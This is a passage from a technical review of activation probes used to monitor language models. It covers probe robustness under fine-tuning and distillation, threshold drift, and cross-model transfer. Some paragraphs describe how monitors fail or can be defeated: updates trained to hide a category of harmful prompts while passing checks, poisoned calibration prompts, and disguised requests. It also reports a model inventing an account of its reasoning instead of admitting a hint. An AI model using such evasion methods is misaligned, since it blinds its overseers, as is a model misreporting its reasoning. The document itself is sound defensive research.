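| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
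| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization, unlike fine-tuning, is meant to keep the model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the activations mostly unchanged too. Merging the fine-tuning correction into the model's weights made no difference to the probe's performance, so the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the software applies them.

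The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models. The exact percentages are less certain than one would expect from 2,520 comparisons, because the 1,680 made after fine-tuning come from only eight fine-tuning runs, four per model. However, when Duan repeated the safety fine-tune with three random seeds, the median changes differed by at most 0.024.

Duan calls QLoRA especially damaging, but the table compares a safety fine-tune with an average over three kinds of fine-tune. Bakker and Louizos (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuning two Qwen2.5 models on the same refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA. Standard probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC on average with either method, and neither method was consistently worse.

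### Which probes fail

The damage also depended on the property. The shares in this table cover all twelve updates.

| Property | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false alarms | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful request | 0.95 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
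| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

Only 16 of the 840 comparisons after quantization had a large drop, so at least 344 of the 360 large drops for personal data came after fine-tuning. That is at least 82% of the fine-tuned cases for that property. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow property that depends on small details of the text, and that fine-tuning displaces such details more easily than it does a broad topic like harm. The privacy fine-tune also trained the model directly on how to handle personal data.

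The recall figures are noisy because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, so a 1% limit on false alarms allows at most one. Still, recall fell by 10 points or more for two properties whose AUROC barely changed.

Refusal probes may be less robust than Duan's results suggest. Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest and, like Duan, had a version of Qwen2.5-7B among their models. On that model, fine-tuning with only 256 or 512 refusal examples lowered the AUROC of their standard probes by 0.05 to 0.08 on average, although their anchored probes, a different design, lost much less. How well a property's probe survives therefore seems to depend on the fine-tuning recipe, and Duan's ranking of the four properties may not hold for other recipes.

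Duan also tried to predict the damage to a probe before running any test on the updated model. The predictors used features such as the kind of update, the layer and the distance between the two classes in the original activations. For a kind of update missing from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the difference was smaller, 0.67 compared with 0.64. An operator with many probes could use these predictions to decide which to check first.

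### A lost signal or a moved one

A frozen probe can fail because the model no longer represents the property or because it represents the property in a different direction. To tell these apart, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases and calculated how much of the loss they recovered:

recovery = (AUROC of new probe − AUROC of frozen probe) / (AUROC before update − AUROC of frozen probe)

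If a probe's score falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and a new probe reaches 0.948, the new probe has recovered 0.98 of the loss. The median recovery in Duan's test was 0.981, so the information was nearly always still there. A new probe could also succeed by reading a second copy of the information, as in Jiang's experiments, but the difference doesn't matter to an operator. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in *Feature Drift*. A model's component features remain relevant after chat training, but their activity shifts.

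Training a new probe requires labelled examples. Duan's repair, label-free realignment, avoids this by translating the new activations back into the old ones:

1. The operator collects prompts without labels, separate from those in the test.
2. The operator runs each prompt through the old and the updated model and saves both activations at the probe's layer.
3. The operator fits a matrix A that turns each updated activation into something close to its old counterpart.
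4. For a new prompt, the system computes the updated model's activation, multiplies it by A and gives the result to the old probe.

The probe from the first worked example, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, gave the activation (1.0, 0.4) a score of 1.1, or a probability of 75%. Suppose an update rotates all activations by 90 degrees, so this one becomes (−0.4, 1.0). The frozen probe now gives it a score of 2 × (−0.4) − 1.0 − 0.5 = −2.3, or 9%. A matrix that rotates activations back by 90 degrees restores (1.0, 0.4) and the score of 1.1. Finding this matrix doesn't require labels for whether the text is fiction, and the same matrix works for every other linear probe at that layer.

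Duan tested the repair in 216 cases. In 105, the probe had not degraded enough to need it, and the repair worked in the other 111. A repair counted as working if it regained half the lost AUROC or brought the probe back above 0.70. This criterion was lenient, but the probes recovered much more than it required. Probes for personal data returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, from an original 0.855, and probes for harmful requests ended slightly above their original score. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depends on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

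The repair tests don't show how well probes that monitor a model's answers would work after an update. In a small check with 12 cases, probes on the response lost 0.082 AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

### Rotation under distillation

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that distillation into a reasoning model did almost no damage to probes, even though it involves far more training than Duan's fine-tunes. The study started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and no chat training. For each, it tested the original developer's chat version and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples made with its R1 reasoning model.

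Tsatsos trained probes on the base models with XSTest's 450 prompts, always holding out whole types of prompt for testing. Tsatsos also measured how far each update rotated the safety direction, which is the difference between the average activations for unsafe and safe prompts.

| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
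| Change in AUROC on XSTest | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUROC on OR-Bench | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The probes weren't trained on OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, so the results on it are good evidence that the transfer isn't specific to XSTest. But XSTest has only 450 prompts, so the true losses on it could be somewhat larger than measured, up to about 0.045 for one of the distilled models.

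A rotation of 30 degrees sounds serious, but it costs a probe little. Let δ be the safety direction before rescaling, so that w·δ is the gap between the probe's average scores for unsafe and safe prompts. If w points along δ and δ then rotates by an angle θ, the gap shrinks to cos θ of its former size. That is 87% at 30 degrees and 82% at 35. When both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread,

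AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 2, the AUROC is 0.92. After a rotation of 35 degrees, d is 1.64 and the AUROC is still 0.88. Even this loss would fall just short of Duan's threshold for a large drop.

The probes did even better, keeping 88 to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved on the distilled models. This is probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. For example, if w = (1, 0) and the safety direction δ changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.2), δ rotates by 31 degrees but w·δ is still 2. The classes were also slightly easier to separate in the distilled models than in the base models, which made up for some of the loss.

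The same geometry allows for Duan's failures. If δ changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the gap in the frozen probe's scores disappears, while a new probe with w = (0, 1) separates the classes as well as before. How well the frozen probe separates the classes depends on how much of δ remains along w and how widely the scores spread around their averages. The angle between the old and new safety directions doesn't determine either, and in Tsatsos's data it did not predict the change in AUROC. Directions for unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

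This shows that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't explain why the probes fared so differently. The choice of property can't fully explain the difference. Tsatsos tested one property, on the prompts where Duan's probes also did best, but Bakker and Louizos saw clear losses on those same prompts. The probes also read different tokens. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, while Duan used only the last token of a prompt in chat format. The model is about to begin its reply at that token, so training on replies may change the activation there most. Nobody has yet tested both methods on the same updates.

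Tsatsos also compared the probes with classifiers that see only the text. The best text classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes on the base models. On OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes 0.67 to 0.84. The Llama probe's margin there was only 0.03, too small to be sure of. The baseline was also weak, because a classifier trained from scratch can't learn much about language from 450 prompts. A classifier built on a separate language model would be a stronger baseline.

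### Alarm thresholds after an update

On OR-Bench, the base-model probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold flagged 38 to 68%, although their AUROC hardly changed. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when all of them shift together.

Suppose a probe for harmful prompts gives harmless prompts scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update to the model raises every score by 1, the same threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean and flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

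| Shift in all scores | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this size in practice. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to give 1% false alarms. They then made 18 comparisons across 16 published updates of models with up to nine billion parameters. In the worst case, when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version, false alarms rose from 1.0 to 15.1%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006. When the next chat version replaced that one, the probe's detection rate fell from 74 to 37%, much as in the last row of the table, and its AUROC fell by 0.004. By Duan's AUROC criteria, none of the 18 probes had degraded.

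Nine of the comparisons started with a base model, and the updated model was mostly its chat version. False alarms at least doubled in eight of these nine. The other nine comparisons mostly involved updates to models that already had chat training, and false alarms at least doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the contrast. The second group is probably closer to what a chatbot operator would face.

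An update can also change the spread of the probe's scores. If the standard deviation for harmless prompts grows from 1 to 1.3 and their mean stays at 0, false alarms rise from 1% to 3.7%. In 63 comparisons over several layers, the changes in mean and spread together accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases, compared with 73% for the change in mean alone.

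The operator can detect a change in the probe's false alarm rate without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold, running them through the updated model, and counting how many now score above it. Across 156 comparisons, this check flagged 94% of the cases where false alarms had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2%. The check wrongly flagged 11% of the remaining cases.

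The operator can use the same prompts to correct the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the operator moves the threshold to about the tenth-highest new score. In the example with a shift of +1, the threshold moves to 3.33, and both false alarms and detection return to their old values. In Shire and Kim's nine comparisons that started from base models, correcting the threshold brought average false alarms to within 2% of the target rate. Detection did not always recover fully. In the worst case above, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the correction.

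Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. Duan doesn't specify how to fit the matrix A, so Shire and Kim tried two standard methods. False alarms were more than a factor of 1.5 away from the target in all 27 cases with one method and in 13 of 27 with the other. An operator who realigns the activations still has to check the threshold.

Resetting the threshold works only if the stored prompts resemble what users send. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts from curated collections flagged 12 to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model, although none of the models had been updated. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate closer to 5%, but some kinds of attack then got through. On Llama-2, the detector caught only 11% of one kind, despite an AUROC of 0.94 for it.

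The stored prompts also have to be secure. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores to a collection of 1,000, those ten use up the entire 1% allowance. The new threshold is then higher than every harmless prompt's score, and in Shire and Kim's tests the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A probe may be most at risk from updates that concern the property it monitors. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. The safety data moved the false-alarm rate five to seven times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as the general instructions did, and 25 training steps were enough to do this. Each fine-tune was run only once, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

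An attacker who controls the update can damage the probe more selectively. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or a check on harmless prompts. Testing on a secret set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught all three of these attempts, but Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack results.

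## Whether a probe trained on one model works on another

An updated model starts from the old model's weights, so an update can preserve much of what a probe relies on. Models that different companies trained from scratch have no starting weights in common. If a probe trained on one such model worked on another, an operator who switched models would not have to collect labels again, and researchers could develop a probe on a small model and use it on a large one.

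A probe's weights often don't fit another model because the two models' activations differ in size. A probe for Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 weights, while each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Models also differ in depth, so it isn't obvious which layer of the new model to probe. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained networks to translate activations between seven models. The translations worked best when each layer of one model drew on several neighbouring layers of the other rather than just one.

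Even models with the same width and depth use different coordinates. Training starts from random weights, so the 17th number in one model's activations has no particular relation to the 17th number in another's. In principle, one could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust its weights so that it still produces exactly the same text, but probes trained on the original model would fail on the rotated one.

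Bakker and Louizos tested direct transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. They trained ordinary linear probes on one model using multiple-choice questions, then applied them unchanged to the other. The average AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.966 for probes tested on the model they were trained on. In one test the average was 0.196, which means the probes ranked most pairs of examples in the wrong order.

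### Angles to shared anchors

Bakker and Louizos get around the coordinates by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. They took the idea from Moschella and colleagues, who introduced it as "relative representations" in 2023. If h(x) is the activation for a text x, and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the anchored representation of x is a list of k angles:

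r_i(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(a_i) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a_i)‖) )

Suppose a text has the activation (1.0, 0.4), and two anchors have the activations (2, 0) and (1, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 21.8° and 23.2°. In a second model, all the activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so the text is at (−0.4, 1.0) and the anchors are at (0, 2) and (−1, 1). All three vectors turned together, so the angles between them are the same, and a probe trained on these angles gives the same output for both models.

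Doubling the length of every activation wouldn't change the angles either, but stretching the activations in one direction would. For example, doubling only the second number in the second model moves the text to (1.0, 0.8) and the anchors to (2, 0) and (1, 2), which changes the angles to 38.7° and 24.8°. The method therefore depends on texts with similar activations in one model also having similar activations in the other.

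The number of angles equals the number of anchors, so it is the same for every model. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, computing the angles reduces 131,072 activations to 300 numbers. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations have more influence on the angles.

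Moving a probe then requires running the anchors through the new model once, without labels. The compression does little harm to performance. On the model they were trained on, anchored probes were within 0.014 AUROC of ordinary probes for trivia questions and did better for maths problems (0.818 against 0.779).

### How much performance survives the move

Bakker and Louizos tested four kinds of prediction. On multiple-choice trivia questions, one probe predicted which option the model would choose and another predicted which option was correct. Neither is a correctness probe. A third detected replies that Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, labelled unsafe. A fourth used the first 128 tokens of a solution to a maths problem to predict whether the final answer would be correct.

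The study used six models for trivia and safety and four for maths, and each in turn served as the new model. The probe to move was chosen by how well it worked on the remaining models, so the choice required no labels from the new one. The share kept is the moved probe's AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the same figure for an anchored probe trained on the new model. For maths, this is 0.280 / 0.318 = 88%.

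| Prediction | Trained on the new model | Average moved probe | Chosen moved probe | Share kept by chosen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option the model chooses | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 99% |
| Correct option | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.896 | 91% |
| Unsafe reply | 0.912 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 85% |
| Correct maths solution | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 | 88% |

Without a choice of source model, the shares for safety and maths fall to about 76% and 79%, so an operator with labels for only one older model should expect lower shares than those in the last column.

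Recall fell more than AUROC when probes were moved to a new model. With false alarms limited to 10%, safety probes trained on the new model caught 82% of unsafe replies on one set of prompts and 66% on another, while the moved probes caught 64% and 53%. An operator would also need to set a new threshold. A moved probe rescales the angles with averages from its original model, which may not suit the new one. Using the original averages hardly affected linear probes, but small neural networks had an average score of only 0.577 on the first set of prompts. When Bakker and Louizos rescaled the angles with the new model's anchors instead, the score rose to 0.765.

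The maths probe, moved to a new model, did as well as an ordinary probe trained on that model. When the questions also changed, from competition problems to the school-level problems of GSM8K, the moved probe scored 0.705, while an ordinary probe that stayed on its own model scored 0.630.

Transfer from small to large models also worked well. This table gives the AUROC of probes for the correct option on a broad set of exam questions, using three Llama models of different sizes:

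| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the 1B model did much better on the 70B model than on the 1B model, and nearly matched the probe trained on the 70B model. Labels from a small model, which takes less compute to run, may therefore be enough to build a probe for a large one. Probes moved to a smaller model worked less well, and those moved to the 1B model performed close to chance.

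### Where the moved probes failed

Among the trivia sets, probes transferred worst on TruthfulQA. With two options per question, the chosen transferred probes averaged 0.731, compared with 0.891 for probes trained on the new model. Bakker and Louizos attribute most of the gap to Llama-3.2-3B, where probes from all five other models performed close to chance. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well, so the model's activations did contain the relevant information.

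Llama-3.2-3B also answered only 55.8% of these questions correctly, the lowest share of the six models. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the performance of probes transferred to it was 0.976. This may be because the transferred probes mainly detect which option the model is about to choose, in which case they can find the correct option only about as often as the model does.

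Safety probes did worse on some newer models outside the original group. The table gives AUROC for the two prompt sets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat.

| New model | BeaverTails, trained there | BeaverTails, moved | Toxic-chat, trained there | Toxic-chat, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

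The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these models gave unsafe replies to only 1 to 5% of the prompts, or about two to ten in a test set of 200. One test set for OLMo contained no unsafe replies. The Toxic-chat results rest on more cases, but the transferred probe performs close to one trained on the target model only for OLMo.

Transfer failed most clearly in maths. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe for correct solutions scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model with the same number of examples scored 0.787. Trivia probes had transferred to the same model without difficulty. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, but Bakker and Louizos can't tell whether this caused the failure.

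They also could not find a reliable way to predict such failures without labels. How similarly two models arrange the anchors had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with how well safety probes transferred. An operator therefore still needs some labelled examples from the new model to check whether a moved probe works, though fewer than training a new one would take.

### A linear map between two models

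Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, translated directly between the coordinates of two models. They took one layer, a little before the middle, from each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For every pair of models, they ran 12,800 Wikipedia texts through both and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. The texts had no labels for the concepts that the probes would later detect.

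Let w be a probe for model A. To use it on model B, we need the map that runs in the opposite direction to the probe, from B to A:

h_A ≈ M h_B + c

Putting this into the probe's score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(M h_B + c) = (Mᵀw)·h_B + w·c

where Mᵀ is the transpose of M, the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped. The probe for model B is therefore Mᵀw. The constant w·c matters only for the threshold.

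A probe trained on model A should be converted for use on model B with the map from B to A. Suppose model B stores the same two numbers as model A but makes the first one ten times larger. An activation (3, 2) in A is then (30, 2) in B, and the probe w = (1, 1) gives it a score of 5 in A. The map from B to A divides the first number by ten, so it turns the probe into (0.1, 1), which gives 0.1 × 30 + 2 = 5 in B, the same score as in A. The map from A to B would turn the probe into (10, 1), which gives 10 × 30 + 2 = 302, almost all of it from the first number.

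Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. Adding (1, 1) in model A corresponds to adding (10, 1) in model B, so a steering direction needs the map from A to B, the opposite of what a probe needs. This difference disappears if the models differ only by a rotation, because a rotation's transpose is also its inverse.

The probes distinguished true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and positive from negative restaurant and shop reviews. When Sadeghi and Becker moved the probes between models with the correct map, the probes kept 81 to 91% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5 (chance) in all twelve combinations of concept and model pair. Probes moved to Gemma kept 86 to 91% with the correct map but at most 17% with the wrong one.

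These shares understate the loss, because an AUROC near its maximum falls only slightly when the two classes' scores move closer together. Suppose a probe trained on the new model has an AUROC of 0.97. If scores are normally distributed, the two classes' mean scores are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A moved probe that keeps only 70% of this distance still has an AUROC of 0.91, which is 87% as far above 0.5 as the new model's probe. In the experiments, the moved probes kept 65 to 79% of the distance.

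### Detecting a concept and changing it

The main subject of Sadeghi and Becker is whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering. They compare a range of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how much activations vary within each class, and λ is a number they choose. When λ is very large, w_λ points along the mean difference. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for other reasons.

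For example, let Δμ = (2, 1), with a variance of 16 in the first number and 0.25 in the second. If the scores are normally distributed, a probe along the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.67, because the large variance in the first number hides much of the difference between the classes. With λ = 0, the formula divides each entry of Δμ by the corresponding variance, which gives (0.125, 4). This probe relies almost entirely on the second number and has an AUROC of 0.93. But adding a vector in this direction barely changes the first number, where the class means differ most, so it will steer the model only weakly if the model uses both numbers.

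In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference in all six combinations of model and concept. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted each one's strength until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe then had 21 to 64% of the effect of the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but directions between the two steered better than either.

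A direction that works well as a probe may not steer a model well, and vice versa. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.60 but steered the model about as strongly as Qwen's mean difference steered Qwen. Many other probes also use the mean difference, such as the grammaticality probes of Li and Kim and the trivia probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, so their scores may understate how well a linear probe could do with enough training data.

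Steering directions also seemed to transfer less well than probes. The mean difference kept 44 to 93% of its effect when moved to another model, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this was a smaller share than the probe kept. It was smaller in only nine when Sadeghi and Becker measured the probes by the distance between classes. Under the criteria they had fixed in advance, they could not decide nine of the 12 combinations. All 12 involve the same three models, so they are not independent evidence. The maps also fitted the test texts much less well than the Wikipedia texts, which may account for part of the loss.

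### Whether transfer shows that models think alike

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models' internal representations become more alike as the models become more capable, because the models increasingly represent the same things as similar to each other. Bakker and Louizos found that probes moved from one model to another still worked, and they take this as evidence that models organise information about their own behaviour in compatible ways.

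Another test compared the models' geometry without using a probe. A program matched 600 anchors between two models using only the angles among the anchors. It matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. The rate was 47% for models of the same family on Toxic-chat and 5% for models of different families.

Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, found similar agreement among five small models, one of which isn't a transformer. For each of 160 short texts, they checked which other text had the most similar final-layer activation in each model. On average, this was the same text for two models 32% of the time, and 41% with a second set of texts, compared with less than 1% by chance. The agreement was weaker in the middle layers, which many probes use.

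This is good evidence that models agree on which texts are similar, but it doesn't show that they represent their own behaviour in similar ways. Texts about the same subject share words, and any system that represents language well should place them close together. Gabriel and colleagues found that the models agreed most at the input, before they had done any processing, and attributed this to shared words.

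Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. On BeaverTails, a safety probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved from Mistral to Llama scored 0.429. Similarity between the two models can't alone explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions. The score also depends on the quality of the source probe and on how clearly the target model represents the property.

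### Tracking the question instead of the model

A transfer test usually gives both models the same questions. If the models also tend to behave alike, a probe trained on the first can score well on the second without detecting anything specific to the second. Suppose the two models give the same answer to 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the probe always predicts the first model's answer, even when applied to the second. It is right about the second model 90% of the time, but wrong on all 100 questions where the models differ. An operator would most need a probe of the second model on those 100 questions.

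Gabriel and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. In their shared space, a question's position seemed to predict whether Pythia, one of the five models, would answer it correctly. The nearest other question had the same outcome 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But Pythia answered none of the 24 arithmetic questions correctly and 21 of the 24 factual ones, so the type of question was enough to predict most outcomes. Among the factual questions alone, the nearest question had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with 77% by chance. This difference was not significant, but with only three wrong answers in that group, the test could easily have missed a real signal.

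The same objection applies, to different degrees, to Bakker and Louizos's trivia results. The correct option is the same for every model, so a probe for it doesn't predict a model's behaviour. The chosen option depends on the model, but the models answered 96% of the two-option science questions correctly on average. Two models with that accuracy must choose the same option at least 92% of the time.

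TruthfulQA is more informative, because the models answered only 69% of its two-option questions correctly. A probe that always identified the correct option would predict the model's choice with an AUROC of about 0.69. The probes moved between models averaged 0.970, so they detected more than which option was correct. They could still have benefited from mistakes that the models share. The prediction is also easy, because the model is about to write a single letter, which the activations in its last layers largely determine. An operator could get the same information by letting the model write that letter.

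Sadeghi and Becker also ran a harder test, moving probes that predict whether a model can answer a question. The labels for these probes can differ between models, whereas the truthfulness and sentiment labels depend only on the text. Each model had six attempts at each of 4,000 factual questions, and the label recorded whether any attempt was correct. Agreement between the models' labels was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The moved probes still kept 89 to 96% of the AUROC above 0.5.

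This result is encouraging because, by a rough calculation, the transferred probes predicted the new model's failures better than a perfect record of the original model's failures would have. If two models fail on the same share of questions, such a record has an AUROC of (1 + kappa) / 2, which is 0.78 to 0.83 here. The transferred probes reached about 0.87 or more.

They could still have done so by tracking properties of the question. A score for how obscure the subject is, for example, carries more information than a record of successes and failures, and it might predict both models' results well. The model also declined to answer most of the questions without a correct attempt, rather than getting them wrong. The probe may therefore mostly detect when a model will say "I don't know", which could depend heavily on how familiar the names in the question are.

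Another study shows how much a model can extract from text that a different model wrote. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied which steps in a model's written reasoning are important, meaning that the model can no longer reliably reach the correct answer without them. Probes on the model's own activations distinguished important from removable steps with at least 80% accuracy.

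Nikankin and colleagues then ran the same reasoning through other models and trained new probes on those models' activations. These probes were about as accurate as the original ones and usually agreed with them on individual steps. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models encode importance consistently. But they trained a new probe for each model instead of using one model's probe on another, so the result shows that the models' activations contain similar information about which steps matter, not that they encode it in the same way. The result also suggests that a probe can use the activations of a model that only reads the reasoning and didn't produce it, as we would expect if the probe detects a property of the text.

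Two further tests would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could score moved probes only on prompts where the two models behave differently, since a probe that tracks the prompt has no advantage there. They could also apply an anchored probe to a sentence-embedding model, which turns text into vectors but does not generate answers. If the probe predicted a chatbot's behaviour equally well from those vectors, its success would not be evidence that chatbots represent their own behaviour in similar ways.

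## Whether activations predict more than the text does

A model computes its activations from the text and its own weights, with no other input. If x is the text and θ the weights, the activation is h = f_θ(x), and the output of any probe g,

g(h) = g(f_θ(x))

is also a function of the text. A reader who has the exact text, the weights and enough computing power can therefore match any probe by running the model again. But most readers, such as a person or a second language model, don't have the weights or can't work out what the model would compute from them. A probe could have four kinds of advantage over such a reader, and each needs its own test.

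| Possible advantage | Test |
|---|---|
| Lower cost | Compare the compute that the probe and the reader need for the same accuracy |
| Earlier warning | Give both the text up to the same token, before the behaviour occurs |
| Facts about this particular model | Use cases where different models behave differently on the same text |
| Information the reader can't easily compute | Use the strongest reader available, trained on the same labels |

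The best-established advantage of probes is that they need little extra compute, since probes like Gemini's reuse activations the model computes anyway. Probes can also warn earlier than a monitor that waits for the answer, but a monitor that reads text can make a forecast from the prompt too. The other two advantages are disputed.

Training the text classifier on the same labels as the probe matters because the labels contain information about the model's weights. A text classifier trained on 1,000 of a model's answers, marked right or wrong, may learn that this model is bad at geography. An untrained reader wouldn't know that, so a trained probe could beat the reader without using any information found only in the activations.

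### Decoders that answer questions in words

An ordinary probe predicts only the property that its training data was labeled for. Some newer tools instead feed activations to a language model, called a decoder, which answers questions about them in words. These tools might find facts about a model that nobody had thought to label.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a decoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that works from a short list of concepts. An encoder makes this list from each activation a at layer 15:

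s = TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

W_enc contains one direction for each of 32,768 concepts, so W_enc a + b_enc gives every concept a score. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Suppose there were only three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b_enc were zero. The activation (1.0, 0.4) would give them scores of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.92. If TopK kept two, the scores would become (1.0, 0, 0.92).

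A second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length, a′ = W_emb s. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a LoRA correction, receives these vectors in place of ordinary tokens, followed by a question. Because the encoder never receives the question, it has to keep concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder gets neither the original text nor the full activations, so a person can trace its answer back to the listed concepts. Another model wrote a description of each concept based on texts that activate it.

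Training has two stages:

1. Encoder and decoder first train together on web text, without labels. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations of the last 16, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens of the text.
2. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as the user's marital status. This stage uses 78 attributes and holds out gender and age for testing.

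In a first-stage run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts stopped appearing for any token. Adding a training term that moves unused concepts towards current activations kept over 90% of concepts in use. With at least 36 million tokens of first-stage training, the decoder did about as well on gender and age as LatentQA, an earlier kind of decoder that reads full activations, so the short list of concepts lost little of the information needed for this task.

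Huang, Choi and colleagues then tested the decoder on behaviour that Llama doesn't report reliably. They disguised 50 dangerous requests in three ways, each of which got Llama to comply. When the request was part of a dream in a story, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, while LatentQA and Llama itself did so in fewer than 30%. When the request was split into separate words, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out something important.

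In a second test, the user asked for a prime number, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The decoder revealed the hint far more often, though it did best without the concept limit.

The decoder did better than asking Llama, but these results don't show that it would do better than a strong reader given the same prompts. The shortcut was in the user's message, and the disguised requests still named the dangerous action, so a strong reader might have noticed both. The only text reader tested was Llama itself, a small model that the disguises had fooled.

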